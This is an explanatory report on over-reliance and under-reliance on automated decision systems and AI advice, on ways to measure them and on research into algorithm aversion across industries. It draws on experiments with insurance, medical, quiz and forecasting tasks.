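# Over-trust and under-trust in automated decision systems: how acceptance varies across industries

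## What are over-trust and under-trust in automation?

People over-trust an automated system when they expect more of it than its performance warrants, and under-trust it when they expect less. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, and this report uses the same definition. It covers autopilots, programs that score loan applications and AI chatbots.

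Suppose a reviewer at an insurance company checks claims after a program has marked each one "pay" or "investigate". The program marks a claim for water damage "pay". The photographs in the file are dated two years before the policy began, but the reviewer approves the payment without opening them. The program then marks a car repair "investigate" because another customer has already sent in an invoice with the same number. The reviewer has dealt with that garage for years, assumes the number is a typing error and pays the invoice, which is forged.

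So the same person has made two opposite mistakes with the same program in one morning. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of AI advice, uses the standard names for these mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output.

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
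| **The output is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance (the car repair) |
| **The output is wrong** | Over-reliance (the water damage) | Correct rejection |

Accepting all of a program's output prevents under-reliance but allows every possible case of over-reliance, and rejecting all of it does the reverse. If the program is right about 94 of every 100 claims, a reviewer who accepts everything over-relies six times, while one who rejects everything under-relies 94 times. Accepting everything gives better results, but Raees and Papangelis would not call it appropriate reliance, because the reviewer is only complying. Appropriate reliance means judging in each case whether the output is right and acting accordingly.

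Over-trust and under-trust also occur outside insurance, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error by rejecting automated controllers, and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

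### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that may follow from it. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Drawing on social psychology, they describe a chain in which information and experience shape beliefs about a system, beliefs shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it, so high trust can coexist with low reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

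The reverse also happens, as an experiment on 80 American undergraduates shows. Skitka describes a simplified flying task in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half also had a computerised aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, was not always accurate. Its directives were correct 94% of the time.

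The students put that figure at about 82%, so on average they under-trusted the aid. Yet when it gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, they followed 3.92 on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. An expectation of 82% is still high enough to tempt someone busy with a joystick to obey by default, but obeying was a mistake because the same screen had an accurate gauge.

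Acceptance, by contrast, is the willingness to have a system in the workflow at all. The paper-mill operators refused at this stage, before any question about a particular output arose. People can also accept a system that they do not much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Many respondents doubted that the tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because they lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. A manager who saw only that the courts had adopted the tools could easily conclude that judges and lawyers trusted them.

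People outside research do not readily make these distinctions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults a series of predictions from a skin cancer detection program. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and had great difficulty telling the three apart. High "trust" in a survey may therefore reflect little more than respondents' guesses about how often the system is right, and it does not show what they would do with a wrong answer.

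### Where the terms came from

Much of the older vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who described how people deal with automation using four terms. Use is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, whether operators never turn a system on or reject its output. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. An insurer that gave each reviewer a thousand claims a day to check would be abusing automation in this sense, and misuse would probably follow. Parasuraman and Riley observed that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

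Mosier and Skitka studied misuse more closely, starting with simulated cockpits, and called the tendency behind it automation bias. They defined it as following the machine instead of checking, with automated cues used as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contradictory information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it.

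When Skitka's students followed wrong directives, they made commission errors. The same experiment measured omission errors by having the aid stay silent during six events that called for a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges themselves, missed 0.18. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89, compared with about 84 for students without it. The aid helped on most events but did harm on the few it handled incorrectly, as good but imperfect systems usually do.

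Jovchevski and colleagues stress that over-reliance counts as automation bias only when the person had access to evidence against the machine. If the photographs of the water damage had carried no date, the insurance reviewer would still have accepted a wrong output, but would have had no evidence to overlook. The researchers count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise for the job could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable time and effort. This excludes errors that people make under an impossible workload. The exclusion seems right, and it matters for blame because it stops employers from attributing errors caused by understaffing to bias in their staff.

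They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence, which is a kind of negligence, from a strong form, in which the person looks and follows the machine anyway. As evidence for the strong form, they cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who had judged the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

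One objection is that this is not a bias, because a person who is unsure may be reasonable to defer to a system they know usually does better. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but refuses the loan after an AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers in it, and so has good reason to discount the label. The reply works for that officer, but it is weaker for someone who knows only the system's good general record, has no sign that today's case is unusual, and defers to a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. That person has over-relied, by the definition in the table, but it is hard to say what they should have done differently.

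Lee and See took up the question of what good trust would look like. They described the match between trust and a system's capabilities by three properties:

- **Calibration** is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. Over-trust is poor calibration in one direction. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is poor calibration in the other.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose that three programs are right 60%, 80% and 99% of the time, and a reviewer expects 78%, 80% and 82%. The reviewer is about right on average but has poor resolution, because a wide range of capability has shrunk to a narrow range of trust.
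- **Specificity** has two forms. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part or mode of a system according to its own merits, for instance relying on a claims program to match invoice numbers but not to judge photographs. With high temporal specificity, trust moves as capability moves, so that the reviewer becomes warier in the week after a flood, when the claims look unlike those that the program usually handles.

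Calibration alone can't prevent errors, though it gets most of the attention. A reviewer who correctly believes that a program is right 94% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but still doesn't know which six of the next hundred claims the program will get wrong. Resolution and specificity help identify those claims.

### The kinds of system

What it means to accept or reject an output depends on what the machine puts in front of the person.

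A **risk score** is a number that represents how likely something is, such as a borrower defaulting or a mole being cancerous. The program in the study by Ventura and colleagues gave each image a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a reliability score that showed how closely the image resembled those the program had learned from. One image had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. A reader who saw only the 98 would probably over-trust the prediction, since the image was unlike those the program had learned from. A single case seldom proves a score right or wrong. If a borrower with a 30% risk of default does default, the score may still have been sound. Somebody has to set a threshold before a score becomes a decision that a person can accept or reject.

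An **alert** is a signal that a system gives when it detects some condition, such as a failing engine or a dangerous combination of drugs. When the system wrongly stays silent, people who rely on it make omission errors. People can also make the opposite mistake, disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They trace many false alarms to designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a condition, and that an alarm catches 99% of real cases but also sounds for 5% of healthy patients. Among 100,000 patients, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 4,995 times. A nurse who dismisses every alarm will be right about 98% of the time, but will also dismiss all 99 correct alarms.

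A **recommendation** names an action, such as paying the claim, ordering 400 units or shutting down the left engine. The insurance program gives recommendations, as did the aid in Skitka's experiment. Systems that give them differ widely in how much control they leave to a person. MITRE, an American research organisation, reproduces a scale of ten levels of automation that Parasuraman and two other researchers published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

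A **chatbot's answer** is less clear-cut than any of these, because one answer may contain a dozen separate claims. If a lawyer asks for five precedents and receives four real cases and one that does not exist, copying all five is over-reliance on the fake case, and discarding the whole answer is under-reliance on the other four. The two-by-two table still applies, but to each claim separately, and the person has to separate the claims. The same screen may also have no accurate gauge to check against, so checking can mean looking for evidence elsewhere.

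An **AI agent** uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Its place on the ten-level scale depends largely on how people set it up. A programmer might require approval before an agent deletes a file (level 5) but let it edit code freely and read its report afterwards (level 7). The second arrangement is delegation, which means letting a system decide or act without approving each step. Under delegation, accepting an agent's work often means doing nothing, while rejecting it means stopping the agent or undoing its actions. Some actions cannot be undone, so a person can judge an output correctly but too late, for example by spotting a mistake in an email an hour after the agent sent it.

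## How can over-reliance and under-reliance be measured?

The simplest method is to take cases with known answers, show people a system's output for each, and count what they do with it. Two rates follow:

- **Over-reliance rate** = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- **Under-reliance rate** = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Suppose a program classifies 1,000 insurance claims as valid or invalid and gets 900 right. A reviewer accepts 70 of the 100 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and overrides 90 of the 900 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. The review lowers accuracy from 90% to 84%, because it spoils 90 right answers and corrects only 30 wrong ones. Judging by the two rates alone, the reviewer looks far too trusting, yet the insurer would have done better to accept all of the program's answers.

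Each error caught adds a right answer, and each right answer overridden removes one. A reviewer who catches 30 errors therefore helps only if they override fewer than 30 right answers, which means an under-reliance rate below 3.3%. In general, if the program is right with probability p, a reviewer raises accuracy only when

p × under-reliance rate < (1 − p) × (1 − over-reliance rate)

It gets harder for a reviewer to improve on a program's accuracy as the program gets better. If the program were right on 990 of 1,000 claims and the reviewer accepted 70% of its errors, the reviewer would catch three errors. Review would then improve overall accuracy only if the reviewer overrode no more than two of the 990 right answers.

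The 70% figure also suggests the wrong remedy. Accuracy would rise to 93% if training stopped the reviewer from overriding right answers, but only to 91% if it made them catch every wrong one. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. If correcting a wrong answer prevented more than three times the harm caused by overriding a right one, the reviewer would be worth having even at 84% accuracy.

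The reviewer's error rates depend on the denominator. The 70 wrong outputs that the reviewer accepted are 70% of all wrong outputs, 8% of the 880 accepted outputs and 7% of all claims. The 90 right outputs that the reviewer overrode are 10% of all right outputs and 75% of the 120 overrides.

Some researchers combine the two errors into one "appropriate reliance" score, the share of cases in which people accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Our reviewer would score 84%, but someone who approved everything without looking would score 90%. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the same problem in real data. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that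 explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Starting from the person's own answer

None of these figures shows whether the program changed the reviewer's mind. A reviewer who would have approved a forged claim anyway counts as accepting a wrong output, even though the program did not mislead them. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice.

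Suppose that the reviewer had first judged all 1,000 claims alone. They agreed with the program on 800, of which both got 750 right and 50 wrong. They disagreed on the other 200, where the program was right on 150 and the reviewer on 50. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several measures that researchers use in this situation:

| Measure | Formula | Our reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the system's ÷ all answers | 880 ÷ 1,000 = 88% |
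| Switch fraction | Switches to the system's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to a right system ÷ disagreements where the system was right | 60 ÷ 150 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ disagreements where the person was right | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% |

Of the 70 wrong outputs the reviewer accepted, 50 matched what they already thought. They switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one in only 20 of 50 cases (40%), but kept a wrong answer when the program was right in 90 of 150 (60%). Under-reliance is now the higher rate, although every decision is the same as before. The table also shows that the reviewer had no discernment, because they switched to the program's answer 40% of the time whether it was right or wrong.

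According to Raees and Papangelis, ten studies counted errors in the first way and ten in the second. The other two used a third scheme, which sorts outcomes by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore often can't be compared.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual definitions. When people do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. Our reviewer fits this pattern, with 80% accuracy alone, 84% with the program, and 90% for the program by itself. Yet when researchers count the errors in experiments with this pattern, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice.

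One approach defines reliance as the probability that a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compares it with how often a rational decision-maker would do so given the same information. Someone who sides with the AI more often than that over-relies on it, and someone who does so less often under-relies.

Suppose that 40 of the reviewer's 200 disagreements with the program concern handwritten claims, and the reviewer is right on 30 of those. On the other 160, the program is right 140 times. A rational reviewer would keep their own answer on the handwritten claims and accept the program's on the rest. They would side with the program in 80% of disagreements and get 170 of the 200 right, for an overall accuracy of 92%. The actual reviewer sided with the program in only 40% and got 90 right, so they under-relied on it.

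Guo and colleagues split that shortfall of 80 answers into two parts. **Reliance loss** is what a perfectly discerning person would lose by deferring as rarely as the reviewer did. Such a person would get 110 of the disagreements right, 60 fewer than the ideal. **Discrimination loss** is the remaining 20, which the reviewer lost by deferring on the wrong cases. Three quarters of the shortfall therefore came from deferring too seldom. Telling the reviewer how accurate the program is might reduce the reliance loss, while better incentives or a clearer display might reduce the discrimination loss.

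### Both errors in a quiz game

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance among skilled people who wanted to win. In 24 matches of a quiz game, 23 experienced trivia players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. For each of 1,440 bonus answers, a team first agreed on an answer without AI help. It then saw two AI teammates' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave its final answer. The first answer was right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer 59.4%, and the final answer 81.7%.

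The researchers counted under-reliance when a team's first answer was wrong, at least one AI gave the right one, and the team did not switch. They counted over-reliance when the first answer was right, at least one AI was wrong, and the team switched. Under-reliance was 3.9% and over-reliance was 1.7%, so the researchers concluded that the teams were sometimes too conservative.

The denominators make that conclusion uncertain. In 820 of the 998 cases behind the under-reliance rate, the team was unsure of its first answer and had little reason to keep it. In the 178 cases where the team was confident, it kept its wrong answer 16.9% of the time. Similarly, in 604 of the 666 cases behind the over-reliance rate, at least one AI backed the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. In the other 62, teams abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time. When neither AI backed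 a wrong first answer, teams kept it only 2.0% of the time. So over-reliance was the more common error when neither AI supported the team, though the 12.9% rests on only eight cases. The published counts also call for some caution, because 998 and 666 add up to more than 1,440, even though no answer can start out both right and wrong.

Agreement from an AI could also be harmful. In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other gave the right one, and teams kept their wrong answer 64.5% of the time. These cases account for about half of the under-reliance in the study.

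The game also had buzzer rounds, in which an AI teammate could answer for the team without asking, and the team could only decide in advance whether to mute it. Acceptance rates can't measure this kind of delegation because there is no output to accept or reject. Gor and colleagues instead compared each muting with what a player with perfect foresight would have done. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the mutings came later than they should have, when the AI might already have lost the team points.

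### Measuring how far people move

Many systems give a number, and people can move part of the way towards it. The usual measure is **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a shop manager plans to order 200 units, a system advises 300, and the manager orders 240, the weight given to the advice is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. A weight of zero means the manager ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that this weight is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the system had advised 202 and the manager had ordered 210, the weight would be 5, which is of little use as a measure of reliance.

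The average of this measure depends on whether it includes people who didn't revise their answers. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them an AI-recommended portfolio and let them revise. The average weight was 0.51 among those who revised, but 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included.

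The same experiment offers a more reliable measure. The researchers randomly gave participants either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation, and the difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. People may change their choices when they reconsider them, and some will move towards the advice by chance. Comparing two randomly assigned groups removes that effect.

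A weight of 0.4 may be too much for bad advice and too little for good advice. To find out which, researchers need to know what the evidence deserved. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a model of belief updating for this purpose, which they applied to an experiment with radiologists. It works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

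log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the machine's evidence) + d × log(odds from one's own evidence)

The strength of the machine's evidence is how many times more likely its output would be if the claim being judged were true than if it were false. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the machine's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), so they multiply their own odds by that strength. Agarwal and colleagues define **automation bias** as b > d, which means giving the machine's evidence too much weight relative to one's own, and **automation neglect** as b < d. Their definition of automation bias concerns how people weigh evidence, while Mosier and Skitka's concerns whether people check it.

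Suppose a doctor's own examination suggests a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the machine's output is nine times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one.

- With b = d = 1, the final odds are 9 × ¼ = 2.25, a probability of 69%.
- With b = ½ and d = 1 (automation neglect), they are 3 × ¼ = 0.75, or 43%.
- With b = 1 and d = ½ (automation bias), they are 9 × ½ = 4.5, or 82%.

If the doctor treats whenever disease is more likely than not, automation neglect changes the decision here and automation bias does not.

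People can also go wrong by treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent, which Agarwal and colleagues call **signal dependence neglect**. For example, a doctor might see a shadow on an X-ray and put the odds of disease at 4 to 1. The machine then flags the image, largely because of the same shadow. The flag would multiply the odds by nine for someone who had not seen the X-ray. This doctor has already counted most of that evidence, so the flag should multiply the odds by, say, 1.5, giving 6 to 1, or 86%. A doctor who counts the shadow twice multiplies by nine and gets 36 to 1, or 97%.

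A person whose only error is automation neglect still decides better with the machine than without it, because they use some of its information, but double counting can make a person's decisions worse than if they had never seen the machine's output. The model's drawback is that it requires a lot of data. Researchers have to know the right answer to each case and, ideally, have each person's probability estimate for the same case both with and without the machine.

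### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is much cheaper than measuring their behaviour, but their answers only partly reflect what they do. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI and their tendency to follow its advice, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following it. People with less trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

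People sometimes rely on a system even when they rate it as unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and gave them the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of the first four conversations. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded them 61% of the time on the final question, which they had felt unsure about. Elsewhere in the research, ratings mostly rose and fell with reliance, so they have some value, but they did not reveal this group's over-reliance, where a warning would have been most useful.

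The gap exists partly because people rely on systems for reasons other than expected accuracy. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because it lacked the social barriers that put them off asking a human expert. Similarly, some teachers say they distrust AI but accept its grades.

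Even a trust questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often someone accepts a system's output would not show whether they accept the right outputs.

### Does trust calibration measure anything separate?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have conflated trust calibration, which concerns people's expectations, with appropriate reliance, which concerns their behavior. Researchers measure both in largely the same way, often by counting how often people follow the AI. In a typical experiment, they vary the system's quality and check whether people follow the better version more.

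Suppose a program that assesses insurance claims is right 90% of the time. One reviewer might know this and still override it on the wrong claims, while another might override it because they think it is right only 60% of the time. Both could accept the same number of the program's decisions, though only the second reviewer's trust is badly calibrated.

A defender of these concepts can answer that the fault lies in how they are commonly measured. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration without counting acceptance. They showed each participant one of five sets of 15 skin cancer predictions and compared the participant's ratings with the predictions' actual accuracy. However, participants had difficulty distinguishing trust from accuracy, which leaves some doubt about what the ratings captured. Guo and colleagues' method at least separates deferring too often or too seldom from deferring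 on the wrong cases.

Benk and Sokol argue that Guo's framework works only once someone has settled the options, the payoffs and what counts as a right answer, and that in many real decisions these are not settled. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path and the hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker relied on the tool appropriately by every measure described above. But which path was shorter was the wrong question, because waiting or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

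This second argument is stronger than the first, but it does not apply everywhere. An insurer can often establish whether a claim was forged, and a quizmaster knows the answers, so both can count errors in each direction. The Korean employees had no single correct portfolio to choose, so Choi and colleagues could measure how far the AI's advice moved them, but not how many of them over-relied on it.

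## Why do people refuse automated help that would improve their decisions?

People often turn down good automated advice after they have seen the system make a mistake, especially when the alternative is their own judgment. They also resist systems they can't adjust or that seem unsuited to a case they consider personal. A general dislike of machines explains much less, because people who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to another person's.

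Refusing automated help can lead to worse decisions, because statistical formulas have a long record of beating human judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies on predicting people's health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. The psychologist Paul Meehl had reported a similar pattern in 1954. Many professionals still didn't use formulas, and for decades most explanations for this were based on anecdote.

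### Two experiments with opposite results

Dietvorst and colleagues tested one explanation, that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it err. In the first of their five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They forecast how real former students had ranked among their classmates, using eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model also forecast the rankings from the same facts.

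Three groups began with 15 practice students. After each student, they saw the right answer along with the model's forecast, their own, or both, depending on the group. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were far less likely to bet on the model than those who had not, even though its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Of the 741 people across the five studies who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies with this comparison, the difference could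 have been due to chance.

People who had seen the model perform were still less likely to bet on it when its advantage was much larger, though the difference was smaller. In two online studies, 410 and 1,036 participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Among participants in the larger study who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had.

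People seem to have learned more from the model's mistakes than from their own. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human forecaster's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Afterwards, participants were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of those who rated them equally chose the human.

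Some loss of confidence was justified. Participants with no practice expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got six. Those who had seen it perform still over-trusted it on this measure, expecting about 15. But they under-trusted it on average error, which they put at about six ranks when it was a little over four.

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then advised them that it was 163 pounds, one pound below the true figure. Half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice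 when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from people.

The same thing happened with less mathematical subjects. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 when 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a possible date. Logg and colleagues also showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision-making. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would prefer human advice.

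The two sets of results are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm err, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. Logg also mostly compared the algorithm with another adviser, while Dietvorst mostly compared it with the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested this difference by giving 403 people the airline task without any practice. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own estimate.

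People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway towards the person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and all the way to the algorithm's (a weight of 1). They gave the person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so they fell much further short of the ideal weight with the algorithm.

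### What the meta-analyses found

By 2025 researchers had run enough experiments to pool them in meta-analyses, which express each result as **Cohen's d**. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. In the weight-guessing experiment the difference was 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so d was 0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69% of people in the higher group score above the average of the lower group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Below, d is positive when people favoured AI and negative when they favoured humans.

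Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. When both conditions held, people modestly preferred AI (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they preferred humans by a larger margin (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

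The −0.50 covers several different situations. The supplement to the meta-analysis separates them, dividing the tasks at the median on each condition:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People are most averse to AI that seems less capable, on tasks where nobody needs personal treatment. This is unsurprising, since they are declining what they take to be the worse option. The top right-hand cell is more interesting because it contains people who refuse AI that seems relatively capable. Results also vary widely around the averages. Even in the top left-hand cell, the range that should contain 80% of new results runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some new experiments there would still find aversion.

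Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion varied by setting, with a d of −0.12 in operations and management, −0.19 in healthcare, −0.26 in finance, −0.45 in law and public safety, and −0.80 in transport, though the transport figure rests on only seven results. It also varied with the name used for the system, averaging −0.24 for "algorithms" and −0.83 for "robots".

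Qin and colleagues found the reverse, with people more favourable towards robots than towards intangible algorithms. Zehnle's figure comes from just 13 results, so neither finding reliably predicts how people will react to a robot.

Aversion has also shrunk. In Zehnle's data, the average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. For judgments about AI's competence, as opposed to feelings about it, the recent figure was practically zero (0.02). Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small and decreasing reluctance in 287 results covering more than 119,000 people. But the newest publications in Zehnle's data are from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how people react to the far more capable chatbots and AI agents they use today.

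### What laboratory experiments leave out

Few of these results come from people doing their jobs. Of the 440 results that Zehnle and colleagues analysed, 21 came from field settings. Only 67 were based on what people did, and the rest were based on measures such as attitudes and intentions. Participants had a real incentive to choose well in 52.

It is unclear whether this makes aversion look larger or smaller than it is. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic. But their average effect was −0.25 in field settings and −0.21 in all others, and none of the separate comparisons for field settings, incentives or behaviour was statistically significant.

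These experiments also differ from ordinary work in ways that more realistic incentives would not fix. Dietvorst's participants chose once whether to use the model for all ten forecasts, whereas a claims reviewer can usually accept one recommendation and override the next. Choosing the model saved no effort, since participants had to make their own forecasts anyway. They had no reputation at stake and no manager to answer to, and the model could not take their jobs. The experiments isolate people's reaction to a model's errors, but workers may have several other reasons to resist using one.

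### Why workers resist

**Loss of control** is the cause with the best experimental support. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' results in a mathematics test. They offered participants a statistical model and told them its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

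A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed to accept the model. When they could not adjust its forecasts, 47% chose to use it. When they could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. People with the two-percentile limit moved forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the group with no control, because more of them used the model.

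Zehnle also found more aversion to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28 on average) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05). But people want control over human forecasts too. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could change them. The compromise in these experiments, letting people make small changes, may not be available for yes-or-no decisions. A shop manager can change an order from 300 units to 294, but a loan officer can only approve or refuse a loan, so any control includes the power to reverse the system's answer.

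**Professional identity** is harder to study. Experts may feel that accepting a formula's answer means admitting their training was unnecessary. The closest evidence comes from Logg and colleagues, who compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by a certain date. Members of the public gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

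The professionals ignored advice from people as well as from machines, so this looks like pride rather than a specific objection to machines. It may just be the confidence that comes from making forecasts for a living. The experiment included no question about what accepting advice meant to them, and its comparison of accuracy rests on only three events. For one of those, the advice gave a 12% chance and the event happened, so ignoring the advice was not a mistake. Still, Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about a subject also relied less on a formula and performed worse.

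Experience may also encourage the belief that one's own case is unusual. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare themselves with the model on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (I am much better). In one of the studies about business students, participants rated themselves 3.60 on average for treating each case individually and 3.55 for detecting exceptions. In the studies about airline passengers, where the cases were US states, both averages were close to 3, the point at which neither is better. People apparently believe that a formula can miss what is special about a student, but they don't have the same concern about a state.

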